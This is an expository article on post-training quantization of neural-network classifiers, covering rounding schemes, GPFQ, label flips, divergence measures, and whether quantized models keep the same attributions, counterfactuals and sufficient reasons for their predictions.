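# Does Post-Training Quantization Preserve the Reasons Behind a Classifier's Predictions?

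## What does post-training quantization change in a classifier?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into "pizza" and "steak". Many classifiers are neural networks, and training a neural network produces a long list of numbers, often millions. Post-training quantization (PTQ) converts those numbers to a less precise format without training the network again, so that the network takes up less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. Guo's *A Survey on Methods and Theories of Quantized Neural Networks* (2018) traces the idea to the 1990s, when engineers wanted networks that were easier to build into digital circuits. Interest revived once networks became too large for phones and embedded devices. VGG-Net, a well-known image classifier, needs about 500 megabytes, for example.

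### From an input to a label

A neural network computes in layers. The first layer takes the input as numbers, such as pixel brightnesses, and each later layer takes the previous layer's output. Each layer contains many neurons, and each neuron multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations vary with the input. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, slide small grids of weights across the picture, so the same weights respond to a pattern wherever it occurs.

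The last layer produces one score for each class, the logit, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label. A further step, softmax, turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With two classes and logits of 2.0 and 0.5, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.18, which are the classifier's confidence in each class. Softmax preserves the order of the logits and depends only on the differences between them, so adding 10 to both would not change the probabilities. The label therefore depends on the margin, the difference between the top logit and the runner-up, which is 1.5 here.

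### The arithmetic of rounding

Networks usually come out of training with 32-bit or 16-bit floating-point weights. An 8-bit integer (INT8) has only 256 possible values, and a 4-bit integer (INT4) has 16. Uniform quantization, the most common scheme according to Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, lays an evenly spaced grid over the range of the weights. The spacing is the scale, $s$. The procedure divides each weight by $s$, rounds the result to the nearest integer and clips any integer that falls outside the permitted range. Multiplying the integer by $s$ again, which is dequantizing, gives the value with which the quantized model in effect computes:

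$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{round}(w/s),\, -N,\, N\big)$$

*Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (Wu, Judd and colleagues, 2020) recommends the symmetric version for weights, in which $N$ is 127 for INT8. By the same convention, $N$ is 7 for INT4.

If a neuron has the weights 0.70, −0.33 and 0.12, an INT4 scale of 0.70/7, or 0.1, puts the largest weight exactly at the end of the grid. Dividing the weights by the scale gives 7, −3.3 and 1.2, which round to 7, −3 and 1. Multiplying by the scale then gives the dequantized weights, 0.7, −0.3 and 0.1. At INT8 the scale is 0.70/127, about 0.0055, so the integers are 127, −60 and 22, and the dequantized weights are roughly 0.70, −0.331 and 0.121. Rounding moves a weight inside the range by at most half a step, which is 0.05 at INT4 and less than 0.003 at INT8. For inputs of 2, 3 and 1, the weighted sum is 0.53 with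 the original weights, 0.529 with the INT8 weights and 0.60 with the INT4 weights.

A smaller scale makes the grid finer but narrows its range. With a scale of 0.05, the INT4 grid would end at 0.35, so clipping would reduce the weight of 0.70 to 0.35. The weight of −0.33 would become −0.35, slightly closer to its true value than before. Choosing the range therefore means balancing clipping error against rounding error. A common method is to search for the range that minimises the mean squared difference between the original and quantized values.

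The result also depends on how many weights share a scale. Per-tensor quantization uses one scale for a layer's whole array of weights, and per-channel quantization uses one for each neuron or filter. If a neighbouring neuron had a weight of 7.0, a shared INT4 scale would be 1.0, and the three weights above would become 1, 0 and 0. The same thing happens in real networks. Wu and colleagues rounded the weights of EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier, to INT8 after merging its normalization steps into the weights. This merging is a common way to speed up a network, but it can leave channels with very different ranges. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, the original network scored 76.85%, the per-channel version 76.72% and the per-tensor version 12.93%.

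### Weights alone, or activations too

That experiment left the activations in floating point. Quantizing only the weights mainly saves storage. Krishnamoorthi noted in *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* (2018) that 8-bit weights shrink a 32-bit model to a quarter of its size, even on hardware without 8-bit arithmetic. Integer hardware reaches its full speed only if the activations are integers too. Their range depends on the input, so someone has to run sample inputs, called calibration data, through the network and record which values occur. Nagel and colleagues say this usually requires 500 to 1,000 unlabelled images.

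Activations are often harder to quantize than weights. Wu and colleagues quantized both to INT8 in EfficientNet-B0, and accuracy fell to 22.3% when the range was set to cover the largest activation in the calibration data. The best of their other range-setting rules gave 72.06%. ResNet-50, a larger network, fell only from 76.16% to 76.05% under its best rule. Papers often write W4A8 for 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations. "INT8" alone can mean that only the weights were quantized or that both were, so two results with that label may come from different experiments.

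Calibration data helps choose the rounding without retraining the network. Quantization-aware training (QAT) simulates the rounding during training or fine-tuning, so that the weights can settle where rounding does little harm. A rounding function is flat between its jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and training can't use it to adjust the weights. The standard workaround, the straight-through estimator, treats the slope as 1. Wu and colleagues used QAT to recover EfficientNet-B0's accuracy to 76.95%, and they suggest fine-tuning for about a tenth of the original training schedule. Similarly, Krishnamoorthi found that for a range of convolutional networks at 8 bits, PTQ came within 2% of floating-point accuracy and QAT within 1%.

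Quantization-aware training (QAT) takes extra training time and usually needs labelled data. It also makes it hard to study how rounding affects a model's reasons, because the extra training changes the weights too, and comparing the model before and after cannot separate the two effects. Post-training quantization (PTQ) gives a cleaner comparison because it skips this training.

### Round-to-nearest and GPFQ

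Plain PTQ rounds each weight to its nearest grid point, independently of the others. This keeps each weight as close as possible to its original value, but small errors in many weights can add up in the neuron's output, which is all the next layer receives. In Nagel and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, scores 69.68% on ImageNet at full precision and 23.99% after round-to-nearest with 4-bit weights. AdaRound, a method that uses calibration data to decide whether to round each weight up or down, reaches 68.60% with the same number of bits. In an earlier test on the first layer alone, the best of 100 random up-or-down choices beat round-to-nearest by more than 10%.

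Greedy path-following quantization (GPFQ) goes after the same problem more directly. Zhang, Zhou and Saab (2022), in *Post-training Quantization for Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, extended it from an earlier algorithm by Lybrand and Saab. GPFQ goes through a neuron's weights one at a time and keeps a running total of the error that rounding has so far caused in the neuron's sum on the calibration data. After weight number $t$ the total is

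$$u_t = u_{t-1} + w_t X_t - q_t \tilde{X}_t$$

where $w_t$ is the original weight and $q_t$ the grid value that replaces it. $X_t$ lists the neuron's $t$-th input for every calibration example in the original network, and $\tilde{X}_t$ lists the same input in the network whose earlier layers are already quantized. At each step GPFQ picks the $q_t$ that makes $u_t$ as small as possible. A later weight can thus make up for the rounding of an earlier one, and a later layer for some of the damage in the layers before it. Neurons in the same layer do not affect one another's rounding, so a computer can process them in parallel.

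The three weights from before show the difference when the only calibration example has inputs 2, 3 and 1. The first weight, 0.70, is already on the grid, so it causes no error. The second goes from −0.33 to −0.3, which leaves an error of −0.09 with an input of 3. The third weight originally contributed 0.12, but to cancel that error it should now contribute 0.03, which rounds to zero on the grid.

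| Version | Weights | Sum for inputs 2, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 | 0.53 |
| INT8, round-to-nearest | 0.70, −0.331, 0.121 | 0.529 |
| INT4, round-to-nearest | 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 | 0.60 |
| INT4, GPFQ | 0.7, −0.3, 0 | 0.50 |

GPFQ comes closer to the original sum than round-to-nearest does on the same grid, but only by ignoring the third input. A real run uses hundreds or thousands of calibration examples, which makes such a crude substitution less likely, but GPFQ still optimizes for the sum rather than each input's share of it.

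The method preserves accuracy well. Zhang and colleagues' quantized ResNet-18 reached 69.27% accuracy with 5-bit weights, 68.55% with 4-bit and 66.55% with 3-bit, compared with 69.76% at full precision. They also proved that for a single layer, under certain assumptions about its inputs, the relative squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of weights per neuron. Wide layers have more later weights to compensate for earlier errors. *Post-Training Quantization of Generative and Discriminative LSTM Text Classifiers* (2025) also applies the method to networks that classify text.

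### Why the label usually survives

Any remaining error travels through the layers to the logits, where its effect on the label depends on the margin. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, state that the top class stays on top if every logit moves by less than half the margin. The top logit and a rival would together have to move by at least the full margin to meet. Suppose the toy neuron above produces the logit for "bicycle", 0.53, and the only rival logit stays at 0.10. Round-to-nearest at INT4 raises "bicycle" to 0.60, and the label doesn't change. If the rival were at 0.58, the same error of 0.07 would change the label to "bicycle".

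Rounding noise is often small compared with the margin because a neuron typically adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and errors of opposite sign partly cancel. But this does not always happen. Simple per-tensor INT8 quantization cuts the ImageNet accuracy of MobileNetV2, a network for phones, from 71.72% to 0.12%, about the same as guessing. Nagel and colleagues raised it to 52.02% just by subtracting the average error from each layer's output, because much of the damage was a systematic shift, which summing does not cancel.

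Where researchers have measured margins directly, the number of bits strongly affects how much they change. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) compared margins before and after weight rounding in a small text model that chooses among options. At 8 bits the margins were almost unchanged, with an average shift of −0.02. At 3 bits the average shift was −1.23, and the old margins accounted for only 39% of the variation in the new ones. Inputs that were already near a tie are the most at risk of a changed prediction. *Understanding the Energy and Precision Requirements for Online Learning* (2016) similarly bounds how often a quantized linear classifier can disagree with the full-precision one. The bound grows with the square of the grid step and falls as inputs lie further from the decision boundary.

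The margin explains whether a single label changes better than it predicts how many bits a whole network needs. *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026) derives a formula in which the chance of keeping the same top logit depends only on the ratio of margin to noise, but finds that trained networks are much less sensitive to margins than the formula implies. Margins also depend on the inputs. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (Cha, Kwon and Lee, 2026) reports that blur, noise and other corruptions cut the margin by 46% in the image classifiers it tested. The rounding error stayed the same size, so it flipped more labels.

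Quantization can change a classifier's scores considerably even when the predicted label stays the same. *HiFA4* (2026) found that direct 4-bit quantization of a language model's attention computation narrowed the margin on questions that the model answered correctly both before and after. Yang and colleagues illustrate the opposite shift with a model that gives two options 0.51 and 0.49 before quantization and 0.95 and 0.05 after it. An accuracy test would not detect this change because the model still chooses the same answer.

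An accuracy test compares a model's labels with the correct answers. Two models can get equal scores and still disagree on some inputs, which are called flips. The scores also don't measure how a model arrived at a label that stayed the same after quantization. A classifier that says "bicycle" because of the wheels scores the same as one that says it because of the road underneath. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) applied weight-only GPFQ to five image classifiers at INT8 and INT4, saw only a marginal loss of accuracy, and asked whether the quantized networks still reached their answers on the same grounds.

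## If accuracy stays the same, do the individual answers stay the same?

Not necessarily, because a quantized model can correct some of the original's errors while making new ones. There are also stricter kinds of sameness than equal accuracy, and they form a ladder:

| What matches | What that requires | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The same share of correct labels | Which inputs each model gets right |
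| Labels | The same class for every test input | How confident each model is |
| Confidence | The same probabilities for every test input | The outputs for other inputs |
| Function | The same probabilities for every possible input | How each network computes them |
| Internal computation | The same intermediate steps | Nothing that matters here |

A model that meets one requirement also meets every looser one, but it may fail a stricter one. A quantized model that closely matches the original on clean photographs can differ more on blurred or noisy ones, where Cha and colleagues found more flips. Two networks can also compute the same function in different ways. For example, one network might compute the larger of two numbers as $b + \max(0, a-b)$ and another as $a + \max(0, b-a)$. Their outputs always agree, but the first network's hidden neuron is active when $a$ is larger, and the second's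 is active when $b$ is larger.

Rounding nearly always changes the probabilities a little, so the practical question for the stricter requirements is how far a quantized model falls short of them.

### How flips cancel out

Two classifiers that each label 95 of 100 inputs correctly may get the same five wrong. But if their mistakes don't overlap, they give different answers on ten inputs.

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, state this as a theorem. Let $\alpha$ be the accuracy of both models and $c$ the share of inputs that both get right. Each model is then right alone on a share $\alpha - c$, and both are wrong on $1 - 2\alpha + c$. That last share can't be negative, so

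$$\max(0,\ 2\alpha - 1) \le c \le \alpha$$

If the original and quantized models are both 95% accurate, they are both correct on between 90% and 95% of the inputs. At 60% accuracy, that overlap can be anywhere from 20% to 60%, so one model could be right and the other wrong on as many as 80% of the inputs.

When accuracy on a two-class test is near 50%, almost all of a model's answers can flip while its accuracy barely changes. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case on a test of causal reasoning. The small language model Gemma-2B gave the negative answer to every question and scored 50.1%. A 4-bit version gave the positive answer almost every time, which flipped 98.7% of the answers, but it still scored 48.9%.

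Accurate classifiers have less room for their labels to change, but some labels still do. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, prepared four ImageNet classifiers and one text classifier for deployment with four common software tools, then compared every label with the original model's. The 34 strict 32-bit conversions changed no labels, which rules out the conversion software as a source of label changes. One INT8 version of ResNet-50 changed 4.07% of the labels on 7,854 images, while its accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points. These changes corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones. In the remaining hundred or so changes, one wrong label replaced another.

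The flip rate varies between models and methods. Four of the INT8 image classifiers in Rane's tests stayed within a point of their original accuracy but flipped between 2.4% and 4.1% of labels. *CropCop* (2026) reports a quantized plant-disease classifier that agreed with its floating-point version on 99.94% of validation images. Calibration data also affects which labels flip. Rane quantized ResNet-50 twice with the same tool but different sets of 256 calibration images, and the two versions disagreed on 3.44% of inputs. That is almost as often as either disagreed with the original, so a published flip rate describes one build.

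Even when flips nearly cancel, there may be a small real loss in accuracy. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) proposes using McNemar's test to detect such a loss. The test considers only the inputs on which correctness changed and checks whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. For Rane's ResNet-50, 114 of the 216 changes were losses. If losses and gains were equally likely, there would be at least that many losses about 23% of the time. So there is no good evidence that this model got worse, although its answers clearly changed.

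### Flips as a measure of change

Most of this work builds on *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024). Xu and colleagues had already defined a measure of changed labels, "label loyalty", for compressed text models in 2021, but Dutta and colleagues showed how widespread such changes are in large language models answering multiple-choice questions. They count a flip only when an answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which is a narrower definition than Rane's. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised their counts by about 43% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question.

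On that test, an 8-bit version of the model Yi-34b gained 0.05 points of accuracy and flipped 2.51% of answers. A 4-bit version of Llama2-70b lost 0.78 points and flipped 5.65%. Only one method consistently flipped few answers. It used 8-bit weights, left the activations at 16 bits, and flipped between 0.26% and 1.40% of answers on MMLU.

Gains roughly balance losses because wrong answers are easier to change than right ones. This offsets the fact that, on a four-option question, a right answer can go wrong in three ways while a wrong one has only one way to become right. In Llama2-70b, the average gap in probability between the top two options was 0.758 for right answers and 0.434 for wrong ones, so it took less to change a wrong answer. The 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Combined with the accuracy figures, this means that about half of the changed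 wrong answers became right, more than the third that a random switch would give. Dutta and colleagues attribute the excess to the other options not being equally likely.

### Which inputs flip

When quantization preserves accuracy, low margins predict flips well. Rane picked the 200 images with the smallest margins from a separate pool and found that one INT8 version of ResNet-50 flipped 51 of them, compared with 10 of 200 random images. Margins are less predictive when quantization seriously damages a model, as it did MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet-B0 in Rane's tests, because confident labels then flip too.

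Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, studied the images on which compressed and uncompressed networks disagree. They trained 30 networks for each setting and compared the most frequent label for each image. Uncompressed networks were only about 40% accurate on the images where these labels differed, compared with 77% on ImageNet as a whole. In a study with 85 participants, 44% of the disputed images were judged to require a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images. Participants also found more images with several objects and more wrong or inadequate labels among the disputed images.

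These descriptions come mainly from pruning, a form of compression that removes weights. Hooker and colleagues' INT8 networks classified 2,093 of the 50,000 test images differently from the originals, but their 16-bit networks also classified 2,019 differently. In Rane's tests, a 16-bit conversion changed only 10 of 7,854 labels when both versions had the same weights, so most of the INT8 count probably reflects differences between training runs rather than rounding.

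A flip might still be useful as a warning that an answer is unreliable. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested this with 8,398 multiple-choice questions and two small language models. The smaller model scored 49.8% at 6 bits and 49.5% at 8 bits, but 15.8% of its answers differed between the two copies. For the larger model, the accuracies were 67.6% and 67.5%, and 9.8% of answers differed. Disagreement between the copies was hardly better at identifying wrong answers than the 8-bit copy's own uncertainty. For the smaller model, the best disagreement score reached 0.684 and uncertainty reached 0.682, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Disagreements caused by random noise in the weights were about as informative as those caused by rounding, which suggests that disagreements mostly occur on answers that were already fragile.

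### From divergence to flips

Counting flips discards everything about the probabilities except which one is largest. Two common measures compare the full lists of probabilities, $p$ from the original model and $q$ from the quantized one. Total variation is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one list into the other. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence weights the logarithm of each ratio by the original probability:

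$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i| \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL} = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

On a single input, neither measure determines whether the label flips:

| Original | Quantized | Label | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.95, 0.05 | Same | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | Flipped | 0.02 | 0.0008 |

Averages over many inputs behave more regularly. Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.981 between KL divergence and flips on MMLU, across their models and quantization methods. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) then worked out how to convert divergence into flips. A language model chooses each next token (a word or part of a word) from its whole vocabulary, so every step is a classification. Across 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models,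 the share of steps on which the top token changed was close to the average total variation. The median ratio was 1.05, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29.

Flips grow roughly with the square root of KL divergence, because moving every logit by a small amount $\varepsilon$ changes the margin in proportion to $\varepsilon$ but KL in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. Averaging KL before taking the root loses information about how the change is spread across tokens. A KL of 0.0004 on each of 100 tokens has the same average as a KL of 0.04 on one token and zero on the other 99, but the square roots add up to ten times as much in the first case. This is why the factor for converting the square root of average KL to a flip rate varied fourfold between models and texts. When Felicio compared copies from different models and texts whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, ranking by KL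 gave the wrong order in 10.8% of cases, and ranking by total variation did so in 1.3%.

Flips and total variation are nearly equal in experiments, but there are exceptions. On computer code, the median ratio fell to 0.91 for one model. Felicio proves a weaker relationship, that a label can flip only if total variation on that input is at least half the gap between the original model's top two probabilities. A large shift can leave every label unchanged. In Qamar and colleagues' tests, Gemma-2B answered "true" to every question in a reading test at every precision down to 2 bits, so it had no flips, while total variation reached 0.27. But they measured that shift over the whole vocabulary, and the shift between the two possible answers may have been smaller.

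### Distance without direction

Neither flips nor divergence shows whether the changes were for the better. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the two with an identity. If $V$ of $N$ answers change in correctness and a fraction $f$ of those changes are improvements, then

$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \frac{V(2f-1)}{N}$$

For Rane's ResNet-50, $V$ is 216 and $f$ is 102/216, which gives the drop of 0.15 points.

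Nikolić and colleagues compared 28 quantized versions of one language model and 41 of another. Across each full set, versions with higher KL divergence from the original had lower benchmark scores (rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86), but badly damaged versions accounted for most of this relationship. Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24. Neither was distinguishable from zero, though with only 17 and 16 models, the analysis could have missed a modest relationship. In these same groups, KL still correlated with the number of changed answers, at 0.94 and 0.55.

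Felicio gives a starker case, with pruning instead of quantization. Two pruned copies of the same model had equal KL divergence and nearly equal flip rates on a set of mathematics problems, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

### When the label holds but the confidence moves

These changes make it harder to compare the two models' reasons. An attribution map scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the prediction. If the label flips, the two models' maps may explain different classes, so it isn't surprising if they differ. A similar problem can arise when the label stays the same but the confidence falls, as it does for EfficientNet-B0.

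Suppose a photograph's wheels contribute 1.0 to the margin between "bicycle" and its only rival, and the frame contributes 0.5. The total of 1.5 corresponds to a confidence of 0.82. If quantization halves both contributions, confidence drops to 0.68, but the wheels still contribute two thirds of the margin. If the contributions instead become 0.25 for the wheels and 0.5 for the frame, confidence is again 0.68, but the frame now contributes two thirds. Comparing the raw scores in the maps would show a change in both cases, although the balance of evidence shifts only in the second.

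A fair test of whether quantization preserves a classifier's reasons therefore has to use inputs that the original and quantized models label the same way, and compare the models' confidences as well as their maps. If the maps differ where confidence has barely changed, lower confidence can't explain the difference. *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026) records most of the data this test needs. For each image, it stores the predicted class, whether that class was correct, and how similar the two models' softmax outputs were.

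Keeping only the inputs whose label stays the same after quantization removes mostly low-margin inputs. In Rane's tests of DeiT, a transformer image classifier, 84% of one INT8 version's label changes were among the 10% of images with the smallest margins. A study that drops such images should report how many it dropped, since its findings about reasons apply only to the easier images that remain.

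## What would it mean to give the same answer for different reasons?

People who ask for a classifier's reasons may want any of several things, and a quantized model can keep some of them while losing others. For a photograph that a model labels "bicycle", the word "reason" has at least five senses:

| Sense | Question about the photograph |
|---|---|
| Credit | How much of the score for "bicycle" came from the wheels, the frame and the road? |
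| Counterfactual | Which changes to the photograph would have produced another label? |
| Sufficient reason | What is the smallest set of pixels that guarantees "bicycle", whatever the other pixels show? |
| Internal computation | Which intermediate features did the network compute, and how did it combine them? |
| Stated reason | What does the model reply when someone asks it why? |

An image classifier is too large to work through by hand, but three weights are enough to show that these senses can disagree.

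### A classifier with three weights

Take a linear classifier with the weights 7.0, 0.6 and 0.4 that answers "yes" if the weighted sum of its three input features is above zero. At INT4 the largest weight sets the scale to 7.0/7, or 1, so the weights become 7, 1 and 0, and the third feature drops out. The quantized score differs from the original by

$$(7x_1 + x_2) - (7x_1 + 0.6x_2 + 0.4x_3) = 0.4\,(x_2 - x_3)$$

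The scores are therefore identical whenever features 2 and 3 are equal. That might be true throughout a test set, for instance if both features record the same length, one measured in centimetres and the other in inches, and both are converted to a common standardized scale. On such a test set, the two models would have the same accuracy, labels and confidence.

The table compares them and an INT8 version. Every row except the last uses the input (0, 1, 1). For the sufficient reason, feature 1 stays at 0 and the other features can take any value between −1 and 1.

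| | Full precision | INT8 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7.0, 0.6, 0.4 | 7.0, 0.606, 0.386 | 7, 1, 0 |
| Score | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Credit for features 2 and 3 | 60% and 40% | 61% and 39% | 100% and 0% |
| Value of feature 2 at which the label changes | −0.67 | −0.64 | 0 |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Feature 2 | Feature 2 | Feature 2 |
| Answer for (0, −0.5, 1) | Yes (0.1) | Yes (0.08) | No (−0.5) |

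So whether the INT4 model has "the same reasons" for its answer to (0, 1, 1) depends on what "reasons" means. The smallest sufficient reason is the same, but the credit and the counterfactual have changed.

### Dividing up the credit

The credit in the table is each weight times the feature's value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) report in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that practitioners usually inspect linear models this way. Even with reasons defined this way, whether two models have different reasons depends on what counts as a difference. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) look for models that predict alike but rank the features differently. By that criterion, the two models' reasons are the same here, because both rank feature 2 first and feature 3 second.

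In a deep network, the effect of a feature varies with the input, so there is no fixed weight to multiply by. The slope of the output at the input is an obvious substitute, but it can miss a feature that clearly mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so $x$ would get no credit for an output that it alone produced. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and adds up the slopes on a straight path to the input:

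$$\text{credit}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

These credits sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. For a linear model with a baseline of zeros, each credit is the feature's weight times its value.

Other reasonable rules can divide the same total differently. If a model outputs the smaller of two numbers and the input is (1, 3), integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gives all the credit to the 1, because only that number limits the result. The Shapley–Shubik rule, which averages each feature's effect over the orders in which the features could change from their baseline values, gives each number half. Because both divisions are defensible, a comparison between two models has to use the same rule and baseline for both.

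### What would change the answer

A counterfactual explanation names a change to some input variables, ideally as small as possible, that would have produced a different result with the others held constant. For example, a lender might tell an applicant, "You were denied a loan because your annual income was £30,000. If it had been £45,000, you would have been offered one." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) use an example like this in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to argue that people can get a useful explanation without learning anything about a model's internal logic.

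Quantizing the model can invalidate this kind of advice. Suppose an applicant has the features (0, −1, 1). Both the full-precision and the INT4 classifier answer "no", with scores of −0.2 and −1. The full-precision model would answer "yes" if feature 2 rose from −1 to −0.6, but the INT4 model would still answer "no" because it requires a value above 0. The required increase has tripled, from 0.33 to 1.

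Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *When Bits Break Recourse*, measured this effect on ADULT, a standard dataset for predicting income from census records. They computed changes that would reverse the full-precision model's decision, then applied them to quantized models. With a method that chose the number of bits for each layer to protect accuracy, 12.1% of the changes no longer worked, and the smallest change that worked was 16.2% larger on average. Much of their work concerns quantization-aware training, so rounding alone may not account for these figures. The results still show that counterfactuals can fail when quantization is designed to protect accuracy.

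### What guarantees the answer

A sufficient reason is a set of facts about an input that fixes the classifier's answer whatever the other features are, and that would no longer fix it if any fact were dropped. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, give the example of a college admissions classifier that admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and have at least one of a high grade average, work experience or an earlier application. Greg passed the exam, has work experience and has applied before. His admission has two sufficient reasons, the exam with the work experience and the exam with the earlier application. Susan passed the exam and has high grades, but she has no work experience and is applying for the first time, so her only sufficient reason is the exam with the grades.

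A second classifier also accepts a rich hometown in place of high grades. Susan comes from one. Both classifiers admit her, and "exam and grades" is a sufficient reason in both. But the second classifier has another sufficient reason, "exam and hometown", and would have admitted her even with poor grades. Someone who compared one sufficient reason from each model could miss this. Darwiche and Hirth therefore define the complete reason for a decision, which joins all its sufficient reasons with "or" and so differs between Susan's two admissions.

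With numerical features, the guarantee has to hold over a stated range of values. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) uses such a definition for neural networks, under the name "abductive explanation". For linear classifiers, *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher et al., 2020) finds a smallest sufficient reason by calculating how far each feature could lower the score. It then fixes features one at a time, starting with the one that could lower the score most, until the remaining ones can no longer change the answer.

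In the three-weight example, the full-precision score for (0, 1, 1) is 1.0. Lowering feature 3 from 1 to −1 would reduce the score by 0.8 and leave the answer at "yes", while the same change to feature 2 would reduce it by 1.2 and change the answer. Feature 2 is therefore enough on its own to give a "yes", but feature 3 is not. In the INT4 model, lowering feature 3 cannot reduce the score, so feature 2 is again enough.

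This agreement depends on the range. If the features could go down to −2, feature 3 could lower the full-precision model's score by 1.2, and that model's sufficient reason would have to include both features 2 and 3. The INT4 model's would still include only feature 2. If feature 1 could vary too, it could lower the score by 7, so both models' sufficient reasons would have to include it. Its contribution to the score is 7 × 0 = 0, so a feature can be needed to guarantee the prediction even when it contributes nothing to the score.

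Sufficient reasons are hard to compute for large networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that even checking whether a given set of features is sufficient is NP-complete for a neural network, so no known method is fast in every case. Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, made the problem more manageable by training small digit classifiers whose weights could take only two or three values. Such networks translate into logical formulas that standard solvers can handle. Very coarse weights may therefore make this sense of "reason" easier to study, although these networks were trained with coarse weights from the start, not rounded after training.

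### What two identical functions must share

Two models that compute the same function have the same counterfactuals and sufficient reasons, because these explanations depend only on what the model would output for other inputs.

Credit is also the same if the rule for assigning it depends only on the function the network computes. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance. Slopes have it, as does integrated gradients, which is built from slopes. Two other well-known methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLift, pass credit back through the network one layer at a time and can give different results for networks with identical outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a flaw because the credit would depend on details that don't affect any prediction.

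The INT4 classifier could match the original on every input in a test set and still differ in credit and counterfactuals, because the two functions differ on inputs outside it. A test set in which features 2 and 3 are always equal never includes an input like (0, −0.5, 1). Counterfactuals and sufficient reasons depend explicitly on the classifier's outputs for such inputs. Credit depends on them indirectly, because the slope for feature 2 describes how the output changes when that feature moves and feature 3 stays fixed.

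*CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) goes beyond a test set by using a formal verifier to look for any input within a specified region where the original and quantized networks choose different labels. If the verifier finds one, a search program picks a new number of bits for each layer and the check starts again. Success guarantees that the labels match throughout the region, so counterfactuals and sufficient reasons confined to it match too.

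Credit could still change even if the two models agreed throughout a region. With feature 1 at 0 and the other two anywhere between 0.1 and 1, the full-precision and INT4 classifiers both always answer "yes", but at (0, 1, 1) quantization shifts the credit from 60/40 to 100/0.

### How the network gets there

Two models that compute the same function can have different reasons only if "reasons" means internal computation. For example, the three-weight classifier could have a hidden layer with two neurons. One passes on feature 1, and the output layer multiplies it by 7. The other computes $0.3x_2 + 0.2x_3$, and the output layer multiplies that by 2. The result is still $7x_1 + 0.6x_2 + 0.4x_3$, so credit, counterfactuals and sufficient reasons are unchanged.

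Rounding affects the two versions differently, however. At INT4, with one scale per layer, the output weights 7 and 2 do not change. The largest weight in the hidden layer is 1, so its scale is 1/7, and 0.3 and 0.2 become 2/7 and 1/7. The network now computes about $7x_1 + 0.57x_2 + 0.29x_3$. For the input (0, 1, 1), the credit is 67% and 33%, compared with 100% and 0% in the version without a hidden layer. Quantization therefore shifts the credit by different amounts in two networks that previously gave the same output for every input.

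Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that a network's hidden activations can change greatly without changing its predictions. They adjusted the weights of a digit classifier with 1,024 hidden neurons until its hidden activations for 1,024 images, displayed together, formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted labels stayed the same for the entire training set.

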